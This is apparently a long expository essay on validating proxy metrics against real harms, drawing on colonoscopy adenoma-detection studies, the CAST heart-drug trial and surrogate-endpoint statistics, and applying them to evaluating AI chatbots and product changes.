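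### Better doctors or healthier patients?

Patients aren't randomly assigned to doctors, so a doctor with a high ADR might work in an area where people would have had fewer cancers anyway. Statistical adjustment removes only recorded differences.

A British trial gives a better check. Between 1994 and 1999, researchers recruited people aged 55 to 64 and randomly invited a third of them to have a flexible sigmoidoscopy, an examination of only the lower part of the large bowel. One doctor performed nearly all the examinations at each centre, so each doctor had a local comparison group of people who were not invited. *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening Associated With Lower Long-Term Colorectal Cancer* (Cross, Robbins and colleagues, 2022) grouped 13 of the centres by their main doctor's ADR and followed the participants for a median of 17 years.

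| Centres | Average ADR | Reduction in lower-bowel cancer among people screened |
|---|---|---|
| High detectors (5) | 15% | 66% |
| Intermediate detectors (4) | 12% | 54% |
| Low detectors (4) | 9% | 45% |

Cancer rates among uninvited people were similar in all three groups, so differences between local populations can't explain much of the pattern. The benefit lasted into years 11 to 16, when people screened by high detectors had about a fifth as many lower-bowel cancers as their comparison group, and people screened by low detectors had about half as many.

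However, the trial randomised people to screening, not to doctors with high or low ADRs, and it included only 13 doctors. Doctors with high ADRs also sent more people for a full colonoscopy (6.2% against 4.5%), which may account for some of the benefit. For cancer anywhere in the bowel, the reductions were 42% with high-ADR doctors and 28% with low-ADR doctors, a difference that could be due to chance.

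Most of the extra adenomas that the high detectors found were small. High detectors found adenomas under a centimetre in 12% of people, compared with 7% for low detectors. For larger adenomas, the figures were 3% and 2%. This pattern is equally consistent with small adenomas mattering and with their being a sign of a careful search. The adenoma counts also needed checking, and Cross and colleagues left 367 people out of the ADR calculations because the pathologist at one centre had been diagnosing too many adenomas during its first two months.

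### When doctors raise their rates

A comparison of different doctors can't show what happens when one doctor improves. *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* (2017) followed the same 294 Polish doctors through 146,860 screening colonoscopies between 2004 and 2008. The screening programme gave them feedback each year. The researchers sorted annual ADRs into five bands and counted a doctor as improved if their ADR rose by at least one band or stayed in the top one. By that definition, 219 doctors improved.

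Patients of the doctors who improved had a 37% lower risk of interval cancer (95% confidence interval 12% to 55%) and half the risk of dying from one. For patients of doctors who reached the top band or stayed there, the risk of interval cancer was 73% lower. This evidence was much firmer than the 2010 evidence because it was based on 168 cancers rather than 42.

NEJM Clinician's *The first study to directly link improvement in the adenoma detection rate* lists the bands, which show how low the rates were. The bottom band ended at 11.21%, and the top one began just above 24.56%, far below the current US minimum of 35%. The bands are also a crude way to define improvement. A doctor who went from 11.3% to 15.0% stayed in the same band and did not count as improved, but one who went from 15.0% to 15.2% did. A doctor who stayed at 30% throughout also counted as improved.

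Following the same doctors over time rules out fixed differences between them, such as where they trained, but not other changes that accompany a rise in ADR. A doctor who takes the feedback seriously may also start to remove growths more completely or reschedule badly prepared patients. Every doctor in the programme received feedback, so the study had no comparison group without it.

Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2025), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, extended the work to 789 doctors and 485,615 patients, with a median follow-up of 10.2 years and 1,873 cancers. They fitted connected straight lines to the relationship between ADR and cancer and found that the slope changed at an ADR of 26%. They then compared doctors who improved with doctors who didn't on each side of that point. The table gives cancers per 100,000 person-years.

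| Starting ADR | Improved | Did not improve | Difference with improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 26% | 31.8 | 40.7 | 8.9 fewer (5.1 to 12.7 fewer) |
| Above 26% | 23.4 | 22.5 | 0.9 more (6.5 fewer to 8.3 more) |

Among doctors whose detection rate started below 26%, improvement was associated with a 22% lower rate of cancer. This group included 73% of the doctors, according to Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%* (2025). Pilonis and colleagues found no benefit from improvement among doctors who started above 26%.

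The Polish studies all use data from one national programme, and the 2025 study includes the years that the 2017 study covered, so they are better seen as successive analyses of a growing set of records than as independent confirmations.

### Evidence from doctors with high rates

Several other studies suggest that the benefit continues above a detection rate of 26%. If it does stop there, the US minimum of 35% requires many doctors to make an effort that won't help their patients.

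The most relevant study is a second one from Kaiser, from 2022, which covered colonoscopies in three regions from 2010 to 2017. Lee, a co-author, summarises it in *Time to Increase Adenoma Detection Rate Benchmarks for Screening Colonoscopies*. The 383 doctors performed 852,624 colonoscopies that found no cancer, and 619 patients later developed it. The researchers measured each doctor's ADR in the calendar year before the patient's examination, so the score always came before the outcome. Each additional percentage point of ADR was again associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer. Patients whose doctors had an ADR of 35% to 39.9% had the lowest risk, 59% below that of patients whose doctors had an ADR under 20%.

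Rex cites this result as evidence that protection keeps increasing above 40%, and as grounds for a higher minimum. Lee also favours higher targets, but writes that the study had too few doctors above 40% to show whether raising the rate further lowers the risk. Lee's reading is safer, because the figure of 3% per point comes from a line fitted through all the doctors, most of whom were well below 40%. The line could look much the same if the risk stopped falling at the highest rates. The study also counted sessile serrated lesions towards the ADR, which makes its rates slightly higher than they would be under the standard definition.

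Two other studies cover programmes in which people have a colonoscopy only after a positive stool test. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* (Hsu, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2025) linked 172,536 such colonoscopies in Taiwan to national registries. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk in Fecal Immunochemical Test Screening* (2023) did the same for 49,626 colonoscopies in north-eastern Italy. The table compares their results with those of the first Kaiser study, giving cancers per 10,000 person-years.

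| Study | ADR groups, lowest to highest | Cancer rate in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Corley and colleagues (California) | Medians of 17%, 22%, 26%, 31%, 39% | 9.8, 8.6, 8.0, 7.0, 4.8 |
| *Adenoma Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk in Fecal Immunochemical Test Screening* (Italy) | 20–39.9%, 40–44.9%, 45–49.9%, 50–54.9%, 55–70% | 13.1, 10.6, 7.6, 6.0, 5.8 |
| Hsu and colleagues (Taiwan) | Below 40%, 40–64.9%, 65% or more | 13.6, 7.0, 3.0 |

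In Taiwan, the risk more than halved between the middle group and the top group. In Italy, it fell steeply at first but barely changed between the top two groups, which may indicate a plateau.

Hsu and colleagues had ADRs for Taiwanese hospitals but not for individual doctors, so a hospital's average could hide differences between its doctors. Hospitals' average ADR also rose from 24.6% in 2004 to 51.3% in 2019, and a hospital moved to a higher group as its rate increased. The low group therefore probably contains more examinations from the early years, when equipment and bowel preparation may also have been worse. Similar doubts apply to a 2026 before-and-after comparison, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, in which interval cancers fell after AI tools were introduced.

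Hsu and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have a ceiling. Patients of high-ADR hospitals died of interval cancer less often than those of low-ADR hospitals, at 0.06 against 0.20 per 1,000 person-years. But among patients who did develop an interval cancer, fewer of those from high-ADR hospitals survived five years, 68.7% against 82.0%. This is probably because good doctors prevent the slow-growing cancers and leave the fast or hidden ones that colonoscopy is bad at stopping, rather than because high-ADR hospitals gave worse care.

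The newest Dutch analysis shows yet another pattern, nearly the opposite of the Polish result. It followed 188,730 people whose doctors had told them to return to screening after ten years, and counted 138 cancers that appeared more than four years after the colonoscopy. Compared with patients of doctors in the top fifth, whose ADRs were above 66.8%, patients in the other four groups had hazard ratios of 3.30, 2.52, 3.16 and 2.78, as GI & Hepatology News reported from a conference. If those numbers are right, a doctor who moves from the bottom group to the next-to-top one does not lower patients' risk, but reaching the top group lowers it a great deal.

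### Why the results differ

Small numbers of cancers could explain much of the disagreement. If the five Dutch groups had similar amounts of follow-up, the top group's share of the 138 cancers would be

138 / (1 + 3.30 + 2.52 + 3.16 + 2.78) ≈ 11.

All four ratios depend on those 11 cancers, much as the Polish ratios of 2010 seem to have depended on one cancer. With 16 cancers instead of 11, every ratio would be about a third lower. The lower groups would have had between 27 and 36 cancers each, too few to show a gradual trend among them.

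The same problem affects the Polish comparison above 26%. The widths of the intervals suggest about 65 cancers among patients of doctors who improved and about 90 among patients of those who didn't. Below 26%, each group had around 700. Suppose that improvement above 26% meant a gain of five points, and that each point really did lower the risk by 3%. The rate would then fall by 14%, from 22.5 to 19.3 per 100,000 person-years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about

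(1.96 + 0.84)² × (22.5 + 19.3) × 10⁻⁵ / (3.2 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 3.2 million

person-years in each group, around ten times what the Polish groups appear to have had. The fall of 3.2 also lies well inside the published interval, which allows for 6.5 fewer cancers. Pilonis and colleagues did not find a benefit above 26%, but their data can't rule out one as large as the Kaiser studies would predict.

Their definition of improvement makes a benefit even harder to detect. They sorted doctors into six ADR bands and counted those who stayed in the highest band as improved. Above 26%, the "improved" group therefore included doctors whose ADR hadn't risen.

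The studies also examined different populations. People with a positive stool test are much more likely to have an adenoma, so a doctor with an ADR of 60% in the Netherlands isn't necessarily better than one with 35% in California. The median ADR was 61.3% in the Dutch programme and 21.8% in the Polish one. Results from Taiwan, Italy and the Netherlands show that differences between doctors matter even where ADRs are high, but they can't be used to set a threshold for routine screening. The ADR also depends on the cut-off for a positive stool test, so even these three programmes aren't directly comparable.

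For ordinary colonoscopy, the main disagreement about ADRs above 26% is between the Polish and Californian studies. A general threshold at 26% is hard to reconcile with the first Kaiser study, in which the cancer rate was 8.0 for doctors with a median ADR of 26% and 4.8 for doctors with a median of 39%. But that study, by Corley and colleagues, compared different doctors, whereas the Polish study, by Pilonis and colleagues, compared doctors whose ADR changed with doctors whose ADR didn't. Both results could be correct if a high ADR is mainly a sign of careful searching. A doctor who goes from 12% to 20% has probably started to search properly, but one who goes from 30% to 35% may only be finding more tiny adenomas.

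Nobody has shown that this explanation, though attractive, is true, and the small number of cancers is enough to account for the Polish result without it. There is good evidence that the ADR predicts cancer in ordinary colonoscopy for ADRs up to about 40%, and fairly good evidence that patients benefit when doctors with low rates improve. The claim that patients also benefit when a doctor already above 26% improves rests mainly on comparisons between doctors. Observational records may never settle that claim, and the formal criteria for surrogate endpoints require experiments.

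### Questions for an AI validation study

A study of the companion chatbot's metrics would face the same problems, and it would also have few chatbots to compare. The Kaiser and Polish researchers could compare between 136 and 789 doctors, each with their own ADR, but a company has one chatbot and perhaps a few versions of it. The dependence questionnaire gives each user a score, so the company can still check whether users with high scores fare worse. But the graded-conversation score rates the model as a whole, so researchers would have to pool results from many models and companies to validate it.

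Timing is also harder for AI. Colonoscopy changed slowly enough that doctors in 2014 could still learn from a study of examinations from 1998. A chatbot from three years ago may have little in common with the current one, so researchers would need to repeat the check on newer models. They should also plan a long follow-up, because half of the post-colonoscopy cancers among Dutch patients followed for at least eight years appeared after the fifth year.

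In the order in which the colonoscopy researchers took them up, the questions are:

1. Do people with worse scores suffer the harm more often? Suppose 8% of users score 3 or more on the dependence questionnaire, and that 8% of those users become isolated or start treatment for depression within three years, against 4% of the rest. With 2,000 users, the 95% interval around the doubled risk would run from about 1.1 to 3.6. With 20,000, it would run from about 1.7 to 2.4. The company should test its other metrics on the same users, since one of them may predict better.

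2. Does the risk rise steadily with the score, and does the link survive adjustment? Researchers should compare several levels of dependence instead of picking one cut-off. They also need to adjust for how lonely and how socially active users were at the start, as Corley and colleagues adjusted for age and illness. If most of the harm occurs among people who already had depression, the result may not apply to the healthy adults in the company's specification.

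3. Would these users have fared worse anyway? Cross and colleagues could answer this because each doctor had a local comparison group. The company needs a comparison group of non-users in each country where it sells the product, and should check that these groups resemble each other before it credits one country's version of the chatbot with better results.

4. When the score improves, does the harm fall? If a new version cuts the share of dependent users from 8% to 5%, researchers should follow both sets of users to the three-year outcome. They should record the change in percentage points, because bands can hide large improvements and count small ones. They should also note what else changed, such as a new age limit or a higher price, since either could alter who uses the chatbot.

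5. Does the harm keep falling once the score is already good? This takes by far the most data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in three-year harm from 4.2% to 4.1%, researchers would need about 620,000 people in each group. A smaller study that finds no further benefit should publish the largest benefit it could have missed.

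## Testing whether improving the metric reduces the harm

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart-attack survivors whose hearts often produced extra, early beats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did in patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

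The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, of whom 1,727 responded to one of three drugs. Only these people entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. So the drugs had already improved the proxy in every patient who took them in the main trial. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

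| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial and continued with the third drug. Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

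The extra beats did predict sudden death, but the drugs that suppressed them apparently provoked the fatal disturbances they were meant to prevent. No number of records from untreated patients could have revealed this, because the danger came from the treatment.

The evidence for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is better than the evidence for extra heartbeats was, because the Polish researchers followed doctors whose rates rose. But they did not randomly assign those doctors to improve.

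### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this kind of result the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In this paradox, a treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment still does harm.

Suppose the companion-chatbot company releases a colder version to discourage dependence. It randomly assigns 10,000 users to each version and counts how many become isolated or start treatment for depression within three years.

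| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 800 | 500 |
| Harmed among them | 64 (8%) | 50 (10%) |
| Other users | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| Harmed among them | 368 (4%) | 475 (5%) |
| Total harmed | 432 | 525 |

Dependence falls from 8% of users with the old chatbot to 5% with the new, colder version. Dependent users fare worse than others on both versions. Applying the old version's harm rates to the new version's users would predict 420 cases of harm, 12 fewer than before. But cases rise by 93, perhaps because the colder chatbot also rebuffs people in distress.

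The paradox can occur even when the whole effect passes through the proxy. Suppose a new version gives 90 of every 100 users an extra hour a week with other people but takes three hours away from the remaining 10. Average time with others rises by

(90 × 1 − 10 × 3) / 100 = 0.6 hours.

Each extra hour lowers the risk of isolation by 0.1 percentage points for the 90, who have plenty of friends, and by 2 points for the 10, who have few. The average risk therefore changes by

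(90 × −0.1 + 10 × 6) / 100 ≈ +0.5 percentage points.

More companionship is good for everyone in this example, but the people who gain it hardly need it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that rule out the paradox and that researchers can check with observed data. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) also cites work that limits how many people could be harmed when the proxy looks favourable. As a simpler precaution, the company could report results separately for users with few friends.

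### Prentice's criteria

In the year of the first CAST results, the statistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A proxy is a valid surrogate for comparing certain treatments if a test of whether they affect the proxy is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome. Statisticians usually check this with four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the proxy.
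2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The proxy predicts the true outcome.
4. Among people with the same proxy values, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

If *T* is the treatment, *S* the proxy and *Y* the outcome, the fourth condition is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The colder chatbot fails this test because, among users who weren't dependent, 4% came to harm on the old version and 5% on the new one. Knowing the version therefore still helps predict the outcome.

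The fourth condition is hard to meet. Prentice discusses whether "advanced" breast cancer could stand in for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers it left out carried almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that, once a woman had an advanced cancer, her chance of dying didn't depend on whether she had been screened. Meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet, and a cut-off on the dependence questionnaire would raise the same difficulty.

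A proxy that passes the test is valid only for the treatments compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, evidence from doctors who raised their ADR after feedback may not apply to software that raises it by marking growths on the screen.

It is also hard to show that a treatment makes *no* further difference. With 2,000 users on each version of the chatbot instead of 10,000, the one-point gap among non-dependent users would have a margin of error of 1.3 points, and the company could wrongly conclude that the condition held. Something unmeasured may also affect both the proxy and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that Prentice's model doesn't account for such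 common causes, so a proxy can satisfy the fourth condition even if the treatment doesn't work through it.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. He cited a large American trial in which the treated group ended up with better blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits, but without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, separated two questions. The first is whether individuals with better proxy values have better outcomes, after adjusting for treatment. The second is how a treatment's effect on the proxy compares with its effect on the outcome. They measured the second with the relative effect, the effect on the outcome divided by the effect on the proxy.

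If a chatbot update cuts dependence by 3 percentage points and lasting isolation by 0.6 points, the relative effect is 0.2. If that ratio holds, an update that cuts dependence by 5 points should cut isolation by 1 point. A single trial can't test whether the ratio holds. In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and three colleagues extended the method to collections of trials, so that researchers could test for trial-level surrogacy, meaning that treatments with larger effects on the proxy also have larger effects on the outcome. Relying on it requires a randomised comparison in each trial, enough trials to reveal a pattern, and a new treatment that resembles the earlier ones.

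A proxy can meet Prentice's conditions in every trial and still lack trial-level surrogacy. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves this with a simple case. Every treatment raises the proxy by either 1 or 2 units and affects the outcome only through the proxy. But the direction of that effect varies at random between treatments, so half improve the outcome by one unit and half worsen it by one unit, regardless of how much they raise the proxy. Each completed trial would appear to validate the proxy, but the proxy would not help predict whether the next treatment was safe.

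### Combining several early measures

One proxy rarely captures everything a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed a way to combine several early measures into an index that predicts the late outcome. Researchers use older records, which contain the early measures and the eventual outcome but not the new treatment, to learn how much weight to give each measure. They then apply those weights to the early measures from a recent experiment that tests the treatment but does not yet have outcome data.

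Suppose the company's older records show that dependence adds 4 percentage points to a user's risk of harm, and each weekly hour with other people subtracts 0.2 points. In an experiment, a new version lowers the share of dependent users by 0.03 and adds half an hour of company. The predicted effect on harm is

4 × (−0.03) − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.22 percentage points,

or 22 fewer cases per 10,000 users.

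The prediction is correct only under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the treated and untreated people in the experiment are comparable. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: the early measures together satisfy Prentice's fourth condition.
- *Comparability*: people with the same early measures and background have the same average outcome in the older records as in the experiment.

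Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two data sets, even combined. They tried the method on a Californian job-training programme whose nine-year results were already available. They treated Riverside as the new experiment, hid its long-term results, and learned the weights from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The programme had raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

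| Early data used | Employment effect so far | Surrogate index's nine-year prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The benefit faded, so anyone who assumed that the early effect would last would have estimated nearly twice the true figure. The index's estimate was much too low after three months but close after 18 months.

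Athey and colleagues also used the hidden data to check their assumptions. With 18 months of early data, surrogacy held up well, but comparability failed. Average employment was about one point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with similar early records. The prediction was still accurate, presumably because this difference affected treated and untreated people equally and so cancelled out when researchers subtracted one group from the other. A difference that affected only the treated people would have biased the prediction.

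Athey and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, using clickbait as an example. If past advertisements were informative, clicks predicted purchases. But a misleading advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring how long people spend on the seller's website helps to expose it.

Adding more measures to a surrogate index doesn't solve the problem of hidden causes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that if an unmeasured factor drives both short-term and long-term behaviour, the index overestimates the treatment's effect. For example, people with a lot of free time use an app heavily now and are still using it next year, but making the app more absorbing doesn't give anyone more free time.

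### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies trial-level surrogacy to changes in AI products, asking when developers can rely on a test score without running a randomized experiment. They can get a score in a few hours by running the AI system on a set of test tasks. An experiment that randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one takes longer but measures the effect on real people.

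Each past change counts as one trial, with an effect on the score and an effect on users. From a log of such changes, the team estimates how likely a new change is to help or harm users, given its effect on the score. The rule has three parts:

- Ship the change without an experiment if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%.
- Kill it if the chance that it helps them is at most 10%.
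- Otherwise, test it on users.

The team can choose a limit other than 10%. Schultzberg's running example is an AI customer-support agent. The score is the share of its replies that resolve a problem correctly, and the true outcome is the share of problems that stay resolved for seven days without a human stepping in. With Schultzberg's illustrative figures, a change that moves the score by *x* percentage points has a predicted effect on the outcome of

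0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points around that prediction.

| Change in score | Predicted effect on outcome | Chance of no benefit or harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Ship |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | Test |
| 0 points | 0.00 points | 49% | Test |
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Kill |

The exact boundaries are +2.94 and −3.02 points. Even with a fairly strong link between score and outcome, only 14% of changes exceed the upper boundary and 6% fall below the lower one, so about 80% still need an experiment.

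The calculation assumes that past and future changes come from the same population, that the team knows how noisy its measurements are, and that effects follow a bell-shaped distribution. The guarantee can fail if the changes are a hidden mixture of different groups. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a group with a weak and different link between the metric and the harm, and 26% of the changes approved under the rule failed to help, above the guaranteed maximum of 10%.

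The rule also counts a slight worsening and a disaster as one mistake each. A safety team would need a stricter version that limits the chance of harm above a tolerable size.

### How noise and pooling distort the link

R-squared is a convenient summary of trial-level surrogacy. Changes differ in how much they affect the outcome, and R-squared is the share of that variation that their effects on the score account for. In Schultzberg's example, the true R-squared is 0.6, but a team that calculated it directly from its log would get a much lower figure because it would be estimating both effects from limited samples.

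The reliability of each measurement is the real variation between changes divided by the total variation, which includes noise. For the score, the real variance is 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability is 4 / 5 = 0.8. For the outcome, the real variance is 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09, so it is 0.5. The observed R-squared is therefore about

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The team might discard a useful metric for this reason. Schultzberg proposes subtracting the known noise before calculating the link, which removed most of the error in simulations with 200 past changes.

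Noise is a worse problem for rare harms. Suppose 4% of the chatbot's users come to harm, and the true effects of different updates on that rate have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With 2,000 users in each group, the outcome's reliability is about 0.19, and a true R-squared of 0.6 would be measured as 0.09. With 11,200 in each group, it would be measured as 0.27.

The opposite error occurs when the score and the outcome are measured in the same people, since an unusually lonely sample will do badly on both. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the score and the errors in the outcome made a true R-squared of 0.6 look like 0.98. The company could avoid this by randomly splitting the users in each experiment and measuring dependence in one half and isolation in the other.

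Pooling different kinds of change can also create a misleading link between score and outcome. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes, one bad on both score and outcome and the other good on both. The score doesn't predict the outcome within either group, but pooling the groups gives an R-squared of 0.81. Comparing very different AI models can mislead in the same way. A large model may have better scores and happier users than a small one, but slightly improving the large model's score won't necessarily make its users happier.

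Systematic errors by an AI grader are harder to detect. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a new version is 2 points better than the old one, but the grader is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise good replies in the new version's style. The measured change is −0.25 points, and running more test tasks would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

### The test with 183 headlines

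Schultzberg tried the full procedure on experiments by Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored how clearly readers could tell from each headline what they would get. The outcome was how often readers clicked.

Both measurements were precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, so noise couldn't explain a weak result. Even after correction, R-squared was only 0.023. The rule allowed a change to ship only if the score rose by at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to an experiment.

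The result is unsurprising because a clear headline gives readers less reason to click. It is good evidence that the rule withholds approval when a score is irrelevant, but it doesn't show how well better-chosen scores predict outcomes. The 183 cases also involved changes to headlines rather than to an AI system.

### Why shipped changes need random audits

Once a team relies on the rule, it stops measuring outcomes for the changes it ships. In the customer-support example, it would run experiments only on changes that moved the score by between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If developers learned to raise the score a lot without helping customers, the team wouldn't run experiments on those changes.

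In Schultzberg's simulations, a team considered 150 changes per round. From the seventh round, the largest improvements in the score were associated with worse outcomes. The team kept shipping about 19 changes a round, of which roughly six (31%) did no good or did harm. Monitoring the remaining experiments revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

The remedy is to pick a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship and run an experiment on them anyway. The sample has to be random because a team that audited only the changes it doubted would learn little about the ones it trusted. When the simulated team audited 40% of the changes the rule would ship, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four rounds, and the number of bad changes shipped after the break fell from 59 to 23. The audits are less of a burden than they might seem, because a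 team can release a change to most users while keeping a small comparison group on the old version.

A long-term holdout, a group of users from whom a company withholds certain changes, serves a similar purpose over a longer period. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Facebook. The company removed several quality controls, including a clickbait filter, from the feeds of randomly chosen users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A company that judged the controls by the first month would have removed them for everyone.

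### When the outcome takes three years

Customer-support outcomes arrive within seven days, so a large company could quickly log 200 experiments. Lasting isolation takes three years to observe. If each major version of a chatbot counted as one experiment, a company releasing six a year would need 33 years to accumulate 200, and the earliest versions would have little in common with the latest. An audit would also take three years, and the company would keep releasing any harmful changes the audit was meant to catch until it finished.

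Running experiments side by side is faster. The company could create 20 variants that differ in warmth, memory or how often they suggest seeing friends, and assign about 11,200 users to each. The total of about 224,000 users is feasible for a popular product. But the users would have to stay on their variants for three years while the company replaced the underlying model. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving treatments as an unsolved problem, because the final result reflects a sequence of versions. The company could at least hold the difference between variants constant, for example by always keeping one group's chatbot warmer than another's. It would also need a rule for stopping early if one variant proved harmful, as the CAST researchers did.

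Experience from online platforms is only partly reassuring. Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data. But two months is short compared with three years, and these companies were mostly tracking continued use of their products, which could rise because users were becoming isolated. The experts also said reversals are more common when a change affects content quality, and making a chatbot more flattering is probably closer to that case than to a typical Netflix experiment.

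### Intermediate outcomes

The company can shorten the wait by measuring outcomes that occur between the early score and the final harm. The most obvious one is an early version of the harm itself. Sigerson and colleagues report that the short-term effect on the outcome of interest is often hard to improve on as a predictor of the long-term effect. For the chatbot, the company could give users the Lubben questionnaire, which measures social contact, after three months and again after a year, instead of waiting for the third year. This works less well when the harm is new treatment for depression, because few users will have started treatment after three months.

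The company can then check its predictions in stages by predicting the one-year result from the three-month data, comparing the prediction with what happens, and adjusting the weights before predicting year three. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes such a check on a surrogate index for customer revenue. Once 18 months of actual revenue data were available, the estimates from the index were statistically indistinguishable from the true effects after the first month. Targeting customers using only their revenue from the first one to six months had no detectable benefit.

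The three-month dependence questionnaire is a better basis for deciding whether to ship an update than the graded-conversation score. The score is one proxy further from lasting isolation, and each extra proxy in the chain weakens the prediction.

### Carrying a link from one model to the next

The company should repeat the short experiments for every new model. A new model may do well on the graded conversations but behave differently with real users, so a good score may no longer lead to less dependence. The company can reuse the long-term evidence with caution, because the link between spending less time with friends and becoming isolated depends mostly on people, who change more slowly than models.

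| Link | Time to test | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Graded-conversation score → dependence | 3 months | Every new model |
| Dependence → time with other people | 6 to 12 months | Every new model |
| Time with other people → isolation or depression | 3 years | With a new group of users each year |

Sigerson and colleagues give a similar reason for caution about reuse. The experts generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only among experiments of the same kind. An index built on changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to how an app ranks content. Even within one kind of experiment, an index can become outdated. One participant described a hypothetical team that finds that activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60, then sends users a notification every seven days. The notifications raise activity on day 7, but that activity no longer predicts activity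 on day 60 in the same way.

A new chatbot could also harm people in a way that the old one didn't. For example, a model that remembers years of conversation might replace a user's closest friend without reducing the hours the user spends with colleagues and neighbours. Time with other people would look normal even though the user had lost the only person they confided in.

The company can look for such a route before the three-year results arrive. It randomly assigns users to the old or new model, then compares isolation one year after they start among people who had the same dependence scores and social hours at three months. Suppose 3% of these people score as isolated on the old model and 4% on the new one. With 10,000 of them in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about half a percentage point, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. In that case, the three-month measures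 don't capture all of the new model's effect, and the company should stop using the old weights to predict the new model's harm.

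## How metrics are gamed and how to detect it

A proxy that predicts harm well can stop doing so once someone's pay, reputation or product launch depends on it. Doctors have had targets for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) since 2002, so researchers have had plenty of time to look for gaming. They have good evidence that doctors search more carefully when watched, and have clearly shown that a doctor can raise the rate by relabelling examinations. They have much weaker evidence that doctors stop searching after finding one adenoma, although people discuss this behaviour more.

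### Searching harder when watched

Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate*, had nurses secretly time seven experienced doctors at a Swiss university hospital. After four and a half months they told the doctors about the timing and continued for another four and a half. Withdrawing the colonoscope should take at least six minutes when there is nothing to remove. Once the doctors knew they were being timed, the share of these examinations with a withdrawal under six minutes fell from 85.3% to 13.0%. Their adenoma detection rate rose from 21.4% in 355 patients to 36.0% in 203.

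The same doctors produced both figures, so differences in skill between doctors can't explain the rise. The share of men among the patients fell from 55% to 46%, which should have lowered the rate, since men have more adenomas. Something else could still have changed between the two periods.

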